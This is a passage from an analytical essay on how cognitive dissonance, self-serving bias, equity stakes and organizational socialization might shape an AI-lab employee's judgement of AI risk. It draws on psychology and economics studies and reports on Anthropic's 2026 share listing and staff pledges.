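Researchers have also followed people into real jobs. In 1966 the psychologist Victor Vroom reported on business students who had rated employers before and after accepting an offer. They came to think better of the employer they chose and worse of those they rejected. In 1971 Vroom and Edward Deci published a follow-up on the graduates after they had started work. By then, according to Sharot and colleagues, experience of the job had reduced the rise in their opinion of the employer they chose, but they still thought less of those they had turned down. In 1975 Edward Lawler and colleagues reported that accounting students' opinions of the accounting firms they joined similarly rose and later fell.

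The rise in these studies is open to the same objection as Brehm's result, because the researchers sorted employers by the students' own choices. Students may also have learned more about an employer before accepting its offer. The corrected laboratory estimate of 0.40 is therefore a better guide to the effect of choosing itself, even though most of the choices behind it mattered much less.

The later fall in the chosen employer's rating is more informative, because the rating should have stayed high if accepting an offer had only revealed what the graduates already preferred. The graduates apparently lowered it after experiencing the actual job. They had no such experience of the employers they had rejected, which may be why those ratings stayed low. Ruth will soon find out whether her manager is good, but not what the government post would have been like. If she has talked herself into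 thinking that government work on AI is ineffective, that belief could last much longer than her enthusiasm for the lab.

*A six year longitudinal study of graduate expectations* followed British graduates from a few weeks before they started work until five or six years later, and found that their early expectations were still correlated with their job satisfaction and commitment. This does not show that the expectations caused the commitment, because some people may just be more positive about any employer.

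### Changes before the contract

Some of the change in how people see a job happens before they choose it, although dissonance theory places the change after the decision. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak gave people two imaginary job offers and measured how much they valued features of the jobs before, during and after the choice. While still deciding, people came to place more value on the features of the job they would eventually choose and less on those of the other job. Real applicants may do something similar. The management researcher Brian Swider told the University of Florida that applicants often choose between very similar jobs and use biased information to confirm their initial preference.

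If Ruth came to favour the lab during four months of interviews, a survey on her first day would miss much of the change. Researchers would need to record her beliefs before she applied. Asking her later whether her priorities had changed would not be a good substitute. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, followed students from 11 colleges and universities as they looked for jobs. In autumn, 548 students listed up to ten things they wanted from a job. Just over half were still answering the surveys in May, when many had accepted offers. On average, only 26 percent of the things a student listed in either autumn or May appeared on both lists.

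The students did not seem to notice the change. When asked in May whether their preferences had stayed the same, they averaged 5.56 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and their answers had almost no correlation (0.07) with how much their lists had stayed the same. Among students who had accepted an offer, those who thought their preferences had been stable were more satisfied with it. People can leave something off a list and still want it, so the real change was probably smaller than the lists suggest. But the study gives little reason to trust Ruth's memory of what she wanted before the interviews.

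### Hard-won membership

Those four months of interviews might have affected Ruth in another way. Effort justification is valuing a goal or group more because it was hard or unpleasant to reach or join. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills published the classic experiment in 1959. Women students had to pass a test before joining a group that discussed sex. Some had to read obscene material aloud to the experimenter, while others read much milder words. They all then heard a recording of the group's discussion, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had taken the more embarrassing test rated the discussion more highly. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson found a similar effect in 1966 using electric shocks. Stronger shocks made people like the group more, but only when the shocks were part of the initiation.

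These experiments avoid the flaw in Brehm's method because, as Chen and Risen point out, everybody in them agreed to the initiation, whether it was severe or mild. If a quarter of the women had refused the severe version, those who remained would have been unusually keen to join, and would probably have liked the group more anyway. Outside the laboratory, people do refuse. Someone who sits through six rounds of interviews at an AI lab probably wanted to work there more than someone who gave up after two, so a survey of staff would find a link between effort and loyalty even if the effort had not made anyone more loyal.

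Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas looked for the effect in a real group in *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* They followed six sets of new members through induction at an American fraternity, a type of student society known for putting recruits through unpleasant rituals. According to The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), recruits filled in surveys at five points over ten weeks, rating how harsh and how much fun the induction was and how close they felt to the group. They grew closer over time. Cimino said that harshness had a slight positive relationship with solidarity, but that fun mattered far more.

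The result comes from a single fraternity, where inductions may have varied too little in severity to show its full effect. Recruits may also have had more fun because they felt close to the group. Still, effort justification ought to be easy to find in a setting like this, and Cimino and Thomas found very little. If Ruth grows attached to the lab in her first months, it is more likely because she enjoys her colleagues' company than because the interviews were gruelling.

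### Choosing what to believe about danger

A person can like a job more without thinking it any safer. In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled beliefs about danger among workers in hazardous industries. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, workers take dangerous jobs for the higher wages, persuade themselves that the jobs are not dangerous, and then fail to buy safety equipment. Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs, and that beliefs persist once adopted.

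A simplified version of the model has two periods. In the first, a worker in a chemical plant has no protection. In the second, she can buy equipment that removes both the danger and her fear of it. The symbols are:

- *q* is the true chance of an accident in each period, and *b* is the chance she believes in, which she can set anywhere from 0 to *q*.
- *A* is what an accident would cost her.
- *S* is the price of the equipment.
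- *F* is the cost of living with fear for one period if she believes the truth. Fear shrinks in proportion to her belief, so at belief *b* it costs *F* × *b*/*q*.

In the second period she buys the equipment if its price, *S*, is no more than what she thinks it will save her in accident risk and fear, *bA* + *Fb*/*q*. The lowest belief at which she will buy is therefore *b* = *S* / (*A* + *F*/*q*).

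Suppose *q* is 1 percent, an accident costs $200,000, the equipment costs $1,500, and fear at full strength costs $3,000. Without the equipment, accidents cost her an average of $2,000 per period (1 percent of $200,000), so the equipment is worth buying even ignoring her fear. The lowest belief at which she will buy it is 1,500 / (200,000 + 300,000), or 0.3 percent. The table shows the actual cost to her of three possible beliefs, leaving out the accident risk in the first period, which is the same for all three.

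| Belief about the chance of an accident | Fear in period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (the truth) | $3,000 | Buys equipment: $1,500 | $4,500 |
| 0.3 percent | $900 | Buys equipment: $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Zero | $0 | Refuses it; average accident cost: $2,000 | $2,000 |

She cannot do better with any other belief. Believing the risk is between zero and 0.3 percent would frighten her without leading her to buy the equipment, and believing it is above 0.3 percent would frighten her more than is needed for her to buy it. She does best by believing that the plant is safe, and she then refuses equipment that would have saved her $500. In general, she refuses worthwhile protection when *qA* is greater than *S* but less than *S* plus the fear she would have to feel to want it. With these numbers, she turns down equipment at any price between $1,250 and $2,000. If she did not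 mind fear, she would believe the truth and buy the equipment whenever it was worth the money.

A law requiring the equipment would help her because she could spend the first period without fear and still have protection in the second, for a total of $1,500. By the time the law took effect, though, she would think it was a waste of money. Akerlof and Dickens used reasoning like this to argue that safety laws can benefit the workers they protect.

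People probably can't believe whatever they like. *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (Yang, 2025) assumes that changing a belief carries a mental penalty, which grows the further the new belief is from the old one. In its main example, a worker is offered a job at a plant that uses a chemical she thinks is as likely to be poisonous as safe. A period in the job is worth 2 if the chemical is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, an average of −1. During a recession her alternative is worth −4, so she takes the job, intending to leave when the economy recovers and the alternative is worth 0. But if she has meanwhile come to put the chance of poison below one third, without any new information about the chemical, staying looks better than leaving. Someone who joins an AI lab for two years of experience and then stays might have changed her mind in the same way, though she might also have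 learned that the lab was better than she had thought.

### Do workers really deny danger?

Workers in dangerous jobs generally know that their jobs are dangerous. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24 percent of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, and the proportion rose with the industry's injury rate. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* cites similar findings and adds that workers who saw risks in their jobs received higher pay for them. These results count against the complete denial in the simple model, but not against a smaller bias. If everyone halved their estimate of the danger, loggers would still rate their own work as riskier than dressmakers rate theirs.

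Better evidence of such a bias comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) surveyed American workers in May 2020 whose employers had set a date for their return to the workplace (more than 3,800 workers, according to the University of Michigan). Those due back soon were more optimistic about the risk of infection at work than those with longer to wait, and more pessimistic about the risk at home. Employers had set the dates, so less fearful workers could not choose to return earlier.

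These workers had no choice about returning, and many had not yet gone back, so they were not justifying a decision. Orhun and colleagues attribute the bias to a wish to feel less anxious about what was coming. That supports Akerlof and Dickens's idea that fear can lower a person's estimate of danger, but it also suggests that this can happen even when the person did not choose the danger.

### From the chemical plant to the AI lab

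The model fits an AI lab less well. The chemical worker is exposed to danger because she took the job, but an AI catastrophe could kill Ruth whether she works for the lab or the government. Taking the lab job gives her little extra to fear for herself, though it may make her feel responsible for the danger to everyone else.

The prediction changes if Ruth feels guilt instead of fear, because she can relieve guilt by changing her role beliefs while keeping her risk belief. How guilty she feels depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and how much she thinks her own work adds to that chance. If she decides that her work adds nothing, she can stop feeling guilty while still putting the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. If she decides that her work makes a catastrophe less likely, a higher estimate of that chance even makes the job seem more worthwhile.

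This would explain how people can work at labs and openly state a high risk of catastrophe, as Carlsmith did just before he joined Anthropic. Such statements are hard to reconcile with the chemical worker's denial, at least for the people who make them, but they don't rule out dissonance about the lab itself. Testing for that would require asking people, before and after they joined, how much good they thought the lab and their own work did. Even if their answers became more favourable, the change might reflect something they had learned.

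Experience is also less likely to correct a mistaken belief about catastrophe than one about working conditions. Loggers see injuries, and Vroom and Deci's graduates found out what their jobs were like. Nobody at an AI lab has seen the catastrophe that Ruth worries about, and a month without one is about equally likely whether the true chance is 10 or 20 percent. If joining the lab did lower her estimate, ordinary experience there might never raise it again.

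Another difference is that the chemical worker pays for her own protective equipment and gets all the benefit. If Ruth's lab delayed a model for six months of testing, she might lose part of her pay and a project she cared about, while the benefit would be spread over everyone in the world. Suppose her share of the cost is $1,500 and the delay reduces the expected harm to her by $20. If she thought only of herself, she would oppose the delay even if she judged the danger accurately. Her opposition would then be evidence about her interests and how much weight she gives to other people's, but it would not show that she had deceived herself about the risk.

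## Do pay and equity bias judgement?

Ruth has a financial reason to oppose a six-month delay even if she judges the danger accurately, but that reason could also distort her judgement. This could happen without cognitive dissonance, because someone with no past statements or actions to justify may still gain more from one conclusion than another, and may favour that conclusion when weighing the evidence.

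The two explanations make different predictions about pay. Under the classic dissonance theory, generous pay gives Ruth less need to believe in the lab, just as students paid $20 to call a dull task interesting had less need to believe it was. The students' payment did not depend on what they believed, but the value of Ruth's equity depends on how well the company does. If financial interest biases her, a larger share grant should make her more favourable to the lab.

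### Plaintiffs and defendants

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to think that what benefits oneself is fair. In one experiment, students imagined that they and another person had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten. The seven-hour worker was paid $25, and the students decided what the ten-hour worker should get. Students who imagined working seven hours chose $30.29 on average, while those who imagined working ten hours chose $35.24, which is almost the same hourly rate as the seven-hour worker's.

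In experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein ran with several colleagues, pairs of students read the same material about a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. The researchers randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what a judge would award, and earned a small bonus if the guess was close to the judge's actual award. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, for real money, while legal costs mounted for both students.

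Students assigned to be plaintiffs guessed higher than those assigned to be defendants. The gap was much smaller when students learned their side only after reading the material. Since everyone read the same pages, most of the bias must have arisen during the reading, as students gave more weight to the evidence that helped them. A later experiment had some students list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

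| What the students did | Gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: learned their side before reading | about $18,600 | 28 percent |
| First experiment: learned their side after reading | about $6,900 | 6 percent |
| Second experiment: negotiated as usual | about $21,800 | 35 percent |
| Second experiment: first listed the weaknesses of their own case | about $4,700 | 4 percent |

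This means that even if Ruth learned something real from inside information, her reading of it may be biased. She read the public research on AI risk before she had an employer to defend, but she sees the lab's unreleased results already knowing which side she is on.

People with long experience and real stakes show a similar bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also studied pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards argue about what comparable districts pay. When the researchers asked both sides which districts were comparable, the average salary in the districts the unions listed was about $700 higher than in those the boards listed. Negotiations were more likely to break down the more the two lists differed.

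### Auditors and debaters

Ruth's job on the safety team is more like an auditor's than a litigant's, because people outside the lab expect her to be impartial. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment on auditors' judgement in a 2002 Harvard Business Review article, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*. Participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The sellers' auditors valued the company more highly than the buyers' auditors did. The researchers then asked for private estimates and offered a reward for matching the opinion of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30 percent higher than the buyers' auditors did.

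*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) also found that people's private judgements shifted along with their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. They attribute the bias to affiliation with an interested party, so Ruth might be biased even if she owned no shares, and selling her shares might not remove the bias.

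Debating competitions offer a test outside the laboratory, because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted in favour of the side they had drawn, and they grew more confident in its position. The shift happened before the debate began, and an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side did not remove it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies.

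Debaters want to win, and they may find it easier to persuade judges of something they believe. But they also prepare by looking for arguments on one side, as the students in the dissonance replication did, and that could have persuaded them even with nothing to win. Neither the auditors nor the debaters owned anything like equity, so these studies are better evidence that a role can bias people than that owning shares does. The bargaining experiments are closer to a test of equity, because the students' earnings depended on the settlement. None of these studies tests whether a stake of millions of dollars biases people more than one of a few dollars.

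### Rewards for accuracy, warnings and disclosure

Paying people to be accurate did not remove the bias in any of these experiments. The debaters still persuaded themselves when the reward was ten times larger. People who were only pretending should have stopped when honesty paid better, so the results suggest that most participants believed what they said. Ruth has no such incentive. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be alive to receive a bonus, and if it doesn't, nobody will pay her one in 2040 for having given the right probability in 2026.

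Warning people about the bias did not help either. In another version of the lawsuit experiment, students read about self-serving bias and took a short test on it before they negotiated. The gap between the two sides stayed about the same. Students expected their opponents to be biased but did not correct for their own bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their awareness. If they are right, Ruth's sincere belief that her shares do not affect her is weak evidence that they don't.

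Writing an essay supporting the opponent's case did not help the students either, which casts doubt on the suggestion that Ruth could correct her bias by arguing against the release for as long as she had argued for it. Listing the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Perhaps people can write a good essay for the other side and still think their own side is stronger, but find it hard to list five faults in their own case without noticing them. The experiment had only about 25 pairs in each group, but listing weaknesses takes little enough effort for Ruth to try it anyway.

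She could also disclose her shares when she writes about AI policy. According to James Martin's summary of the 2002 article, readers cannot accurately correct for a conflict of interest that an auditor has disclosed, and disclosing it could make the auditor more biased. This may be because auditors feel freer to take their client's side once they have warned everybody. Disclosure still tells readers something they would want to know, but it does not improve the discloser's judgement.

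### What lab staff own

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of $44 million each. That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee owns, because a few people own so much. The seven founders' shares were worth about $140 billion at the offer price. If the $232 billion includes those shares, everybody else had about $17 million on average.

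With sums like these, a delay could cost Ruth far more than the $1,500 calculated earlier. If she owned $5 million of shares and a six-month delay lowered their price by 5 percent, she would lose $250,000.

Most employees cannot yet sell all their shares. Some shares have not vested, and employees have also agreed to a lock-up, a period after the listing when shareholders may not sell. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though both periods can end earlier after the company publishes certain results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

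Shares become available for sale in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the schedule from the prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. Holders of all kinds may sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, another 303 million from 5 January, 353 million from 19 January and 353 million from 2 February. About 1.7 billion more become available after the company's annual results.

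Researchers could use such dates to test the financial explanation, which predicts that Ruth's views will shift when she sells. If she sold everything in the spring, had no unvested shares left, and still thought as highly of the lab a year later, her shares would be a less likely reason for her opinion. Comparing employees who sell with employees who keep their shares would be misleading, because people who have lost faith in the company have more reason to sell.

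Staff at a private company may be unable to sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. After such a sale, less of an employee's wealth depends on the share price, though she may also have learned how much her remaining shares could be worth.

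Anthropic's governance takes some account of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust run by "financially disinterested trustees" can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the special shares that give it this power have no economic value. The founders, who do have a financial interest, jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The share price may not affect the trustees' judgement, but they will presumably rely on safety information from employees who own shares.

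### Which beliefs would the money favour?

Owning shares would not necessarily make Ruth think AI is less dangerous. If models will soon do most office work, Anthropic could earn a great deal, but people also have more reason to fear what such models might do. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares despite the warning.

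The belief that would hurt the share price is that something expensive should be done about the danger, such as halting training or holding back the next model. Financial interest should therefore bias Ruth's views on policy and on her employer more than her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. She could keep putting that chance at 20 percent while growing more convinced that a pause would be useless, or that her lab can manage the danger better than anyone else.

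A survey comparing richer and poorer employees would not settle whether pay and equity bias judgement. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and early employees usually own the most valuable shares. The richest staff might therefore be the most worried about AI risk, even if owning shares had made each of them less worried than before.

### Giving the shares away

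Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Canelakes reports that the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding. About half of the staff take part in a programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff.

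A pledge reduces what the donor personally gains from a higher share price. That should help if the thought of a bigger house or an early retirement is distorting her judgement. But until someone sells the shares, the charities' gain depends on the same price. If an employee keeps $1 million of shares and the price falls by 10 percent, she loses $100,000. If she pledges them and the company matches each share with three more, the charities lose $400,000. If she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, pledging the shares gives her four times as much at stake.

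The founders' pledge has a similar effect on a larger scale. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the price falls by $10, a founder who keeps the pledge loses $480 million personally, and the charities lose $1.92 billion. The personal loss would hardly affect the life of someone who still has billions. But if a charity can save a life for $5,000, the charities' loss means 384,000 fewer lives saved. A generous founder may therefore have a stronger reason to want a high share price than a selfish one.

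The same founder should also care about the lives that a safety delay might save. With 8 billion people alive, a delay that lowered the share price by $10 would be worth it on these numbers if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 20,000. (With all seven founders' pledges included, the figure is about 1 in 3,000.) Nobody can estimate the effect of a delay that precisely. A founder who wanted to avoid the delay would only have to believe that its effect was slightly below the threshold, and no evidence could prove them wrong. According to Martin's summary of the 2002 article, very little ambiguity is enough to bias auditors, and the effect of a safety delay is far more ambiguous than a set of accounts.

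None of the experiments described above tested whether a charitable stake biases people as a personal one does. It might bias them less, because charity is less vivid than their own money, or more, because people who watch for bias from greed may not think to watch for bias from generosity. A donor who pledges her shares still has a stake in their price. Selling them and giving away the proceeds would end that stake, apart from any shares she kept or had yet to receive.

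People outside the lab can also have charitable stakes in it. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, moved their early investment in Anthropic into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety work, among other causes, and many nonprofits hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. If Ruth's former employer is one of these nonprofits, her old colleagues have some interest in the share price too. Money might then have moved their views in the same direction as hers, in which case comparing the two would understate its effect on her.

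### Leaving before the first shares vest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI. He told Axios that employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and that he left after four. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI. An industry-wide slowdown would probably make those shares worth less, but a loss of confidence in Anthropic alone might make them worth more.

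Someone who resigns two months before their first shares vest mostly gives up shares that would have vested much later. Suppose an employee has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, with nothing paid out before six months. If she leaves after four months, she gets nothing, and if she waits two more months, she keeps $500,000 but still gives up $3.5 million. The cost of leaving therefore stays high for years, and it rises with the share price because her unvested shares become more valuable.

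Coxon's resignation shows that unvested equity does not stop everybody from leaving or criticising the company, but it is very weak evidence about the average employee. In a company of more than 5,000 people, there would probably be someone like Coxon whether equity swayed a tenth of the staff or nine-tenths. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, which gave any bias little time to develop. He became famous because he resigned, and newspapers would not have written about an employee who talked herself out of the same worries and stayed.

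Researchers could learn more from records of when people resign. Suppose a lab's employees receive their first shares after six months. If few left in their fifth month and many left in their seventh, some of them must have been waiting for their shares. That would be good evidence that equity keeps people at a lab, but it wouldn't show that equity biases their judgement, because those who waited might have been just as worried all along.

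## How do organizations shape newcomers, and what do AI labs do?

Ruth will work with her new colleagues for months before any of her shares vest. On her first day she doesn't know which meetings matter, how to get computing time, or whether a safety researcher may question a release date in a chat channel that the whole company reads. Newcomers generally dislike such uncertainty and look for information to resolve it. They get much of that information from the people around them, who often pass on their own opinions with it.

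### Learning what is normal

Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 256 studies of this process in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*. They describe four signs that a newcomer is adjusting: she knows what her job involves (role clarity), feels able to do it (task mastery), gets on with her colleagues (social acceptance) and thinks she belongs there (perceived fit). Ruth needs her colleagues' help with all four. If she asks how long the lab usually tests a model before release, a colleague might say, "Three weeks, which is plenty." That answer includes a judgement she didn't ask for, from someone who knows the lab much better than she does.

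Ruth also learns by watching. In *Socialization practices and their consequences*, Epstein (1983) describes newcomers as looking for patterns in clues that may be hidden or contradictory, while their experiences challenge their earlier assumptions. Suppose a colleague posts a long criticism of the release date. If a manager thanks him and moves the date, Ruth will conclude that criticism is welcome. If nobody replies, she may conclude that it is pointless, though everyone might have been busy.

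A newcomer who depends on her colleagues for information has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and agreeing with them is one way to do it. She may also come to trust them. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which newcomers became more willing to rely on the people they worked with and to discuss their feelings honestly. This willingness grew in bursts followed by plateaus. Trust would make a newcomer easier to persuade, but it would also help her tell her colleagues that she disagrees.

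Not every newcomer ends up agreeing with the organization. In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, the psychologist Edgar Schein (1968) pointed out that conforming too much to an organization's norms is dangerous, as is conforming too little. In Epstein's summary, Schein distinguished three outcomes. A rebel rejects the organization's norms and values, a conformist accepts them all, and a "creative individualist" accepts only the pivotal ones, which the organization cannot do without.

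Ruth could be a creative individualist at the lab, complaining about its testing, its lobbying and its pay. She could even think privately that the lab should not exist. Carlsmith argued that a job at a lab might be worth doing even if the lab did more harm than good. But every planning meeting would start from the assumption that the lab will train another model. Staff can therefore have lively arguments about almost everything else while hardly anyone at work disputes that the lab should train another model, which is the belief outside critics care about most.

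### Six pairs of tactics

In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, Van Maanen and Schein (1977) proposed a theory of how an organization's treatment of newcomers affects what they become. Researchers still use its six pairs of tactics.

| Pair | Example of the first tactic | Example of the second tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | An army drills recruits as a platoon | A carpenter trains one apprentice |
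| Formal or informal | A police force sends recruits to an academy before they go on patrol | A restaurant has a new waiter serve customers on his first evening |
| Sequential or random | A doctor goes through medical school, an internship and a residency in that order | A manager can reach the top through any mixture of posts |
| Fixed or variable | A university tells a lecturer that it will decide on tenure in her sixth year | A firm promotes people whenever their boss thinks they are ready |
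| Serial or disjunctive | An experienced teacher guides a new one | A company hires its first ethicist, who has nobody to copy |
| Investiture or divestiture | A law firm hires a well-known litigator and tells her to carry on as before | A monastery gives a novice a new name and new clothes |

Later researchers usually group the first tactic of each pair as institutionalized socialization, in which the organization plans a newcomer's early months. The opposite is individualized socialization, in which the organization mostly leaves her to work things out herself.

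Investiture and divestiture matter most for Ruth's beliefs. Investiture affirms a newcomer's existing identity, while divestiture strips it away and builds a new one. A lab that used investiture would tell Ruth that it hired her because she worries about catastrophe, and that she should keep worrying. A lab that used divestiture might tell her that her nonprofit's tests were amateurish and put her on product work for six months, until she saw herself as one of the lab's people rather than a safety researcher who happened to work there.

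Van Maanen and Schein expected investiture, which affirms a newcomer's identity, to leave people free to think for themselves. In Epstein's account of the theory, moderate anxiety goes with new ideas. People with almost no anxiety do what others expect, and people with a great deal either conform to relieve it or rebel. But affirming someone's identity can also make her less critical. If the lab keeps telling Ruth that she is its conscience, she may feel less need to ask whether she should be there.

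It also matters whether Ruth joins alone. Epstein notes that people who go through training as a group may develop their own solidarity and resist the organization. Someone who joins alone depends more on the people who train her, and if those people are all alike, their trainees will become alike too. If ten researchers left Ruth's nonprofit for the lab together, they would probably keep more of their old views than Ruth would by herself.

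Epstein tested the theory by interviewing 13 supervisors in the engineering division of a computer firm with a reputation for innovation. Twelve of them described an unstructured place where newcomers had to find their own way. Epstein included a seventh pair of tactics, about whether one failure ruins a career, and six of the seven matched what the theory predicted for an innovative firm. But Epstein had no other firm to compare it with and did not interview the newcomers, so the study does not show that the tactics made anyone innovative. The supervisors also looked for recruits who were already individualistic and creative, which had produced a rather uniform group of individualists. An organization can safely affirm newcomers' identities if it hires people who already fit.

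### What researchers have measured

Most studies of newcomers report correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two measures have no linear relationship. If *r* is 0.40 and the scores follow a bell curve, someone who is above average on one measure has about a 63 percent chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50 percent if the measures are unrelated. If *r* is 0.12, the chance is about 54 percent. Bauer and colleagues count any correlation above 0.26 as large, a lower threshold than many other fields use.

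Ashforth and Saks (1996), in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers used institutionalized tactics, such as structured training, were more satisfied, identified more with the organization, were more committed to it and were less inclined to quit. They also reported less stress and less confusion about their roles, but they tried less often to change how their jobs were done. This suggests that structured training makes people more comfortable and more conformist, at least in how they work. But the graduates supplied all the data, so cheerful people may have described both their training and their employers generously.

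Bauer had led an earlier meta-analysis, *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), which combined 70 samples of newcomers. The results generally supported a model in which socialization tactics and newcomers' own search for information help them adjust, and those who adjust well are more satisfied, more committed, better at their jobs and more likely to stay. The 2025 meta-analysis used 183 samples and added perceived fit and well-being. The table gives its average correlations between the four signs of adjustment and later outcomes.

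| | Job satisfaction | Commitment to the organization | Intention to leave | Actually leaving | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptance | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| Role clarity | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Task mastery | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Perceived fit | 0.46 | 0.39 | −0.31 | −0.16 | not significant |

Newcomers' commitment is more closely related to social acceptance than to task mastery. If these correlations are causal, Ruth's attachment to the lab will depend more on whether her colleagues welcome her than on how well she does the work. This fits the fraternity study described earlier, in which enjoying the induction mattered far more for closeness than its harshness did.

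Bauer and colleagues also report that institutionalized tactics as a whole had correlations of 0.24 to 0.40 with the four signs of adjustment. The social tactics (guidance from experienced colleagues and affirmation of the newcomer's identity) had the highest correlations, from 0.29 to 0.47. Training newcomers as a group, away from their future colleagues, had the lowest, from 0.10 to 0.30. A good mentor would probably do more to settle Ruth in than a week of induction lectures. Hostile colleagues seem to matter at least as much as helpful ones. Undermining by insiders had correlations of −0.39 to −0.50 with newcomers' acceptance, role clarity and task mastery, though few studies have looked at this.

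None of this proves that the tactics cause the adjustment. Likeable and competent newcomers may attract more help but would have settled in well without it. Bauer and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a third of new hires leave within a year, so a survey at ten months will miss many of the people the organization failed to win over.

### Commitment is not belief

A bigger problem with applying this research to AI labs is that it usually measures satisfaction, commitment, performance and whether people stay in the job, and someone can score highly on all of these without believing what her employer says. Ruth could be deeply committed to the lab and still put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She could also accept everything the lab says about AI and be planning to leave because of her manager.

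The closest measure in the 2025 meta-analysis is whether newcomers trust the organization and think it fair. Its correlations with acceptance, role clarity and task mastery were between 0.24 and 0.35. Trust in an employer is a role belief, as defined earlier, so the measure is relevant. But Bauer and colleagues treated trust as something that helps people adjust, not as a result of adjusting, and each correlation was based on five samples at most.

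Newcomers who tried harder to see their new situation in a good light, which is called positive framing, adjusted better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.49. Positive framing may help people settle in, or settling in may make it easier to be positive. At an AI lab, positive framing could also affect how people judge the risks. Someone who decides that three weeks of testing shows efficiency will probably have an easier first year than someone who finds it alarming.

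Commitment could also affect beliefs indirectly. People who like their colleagues may listen to them more sympathetically, and the longer people stay, the more time their colleagues have to persuade them. Both ideas are plausible, but research on satisfaction and turnover does not test them.

Researchers could test these ideas with existing methods. *Jump-Starting the Socialization Experience* (2020) followed 985 new hires at a large American technology company through their first year, using data from the newcomers, their managers and company records to track role clarity, task mastery and acceptance. A lab could run similar surveys with two more questions, one about the chance of an AI catastrophe and one about whether the lab makes it more or less likely. The first survey should come before job interviews, because views can start to shift during them.

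### Hiring and induction at Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in a junior role when about forty people worked in its office. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes events there between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote down very little at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than exact words, and warns that his account is weighted towards emotionally intense moments. Anthropic has since grown enormously, and he says he has little idea what it is like now.

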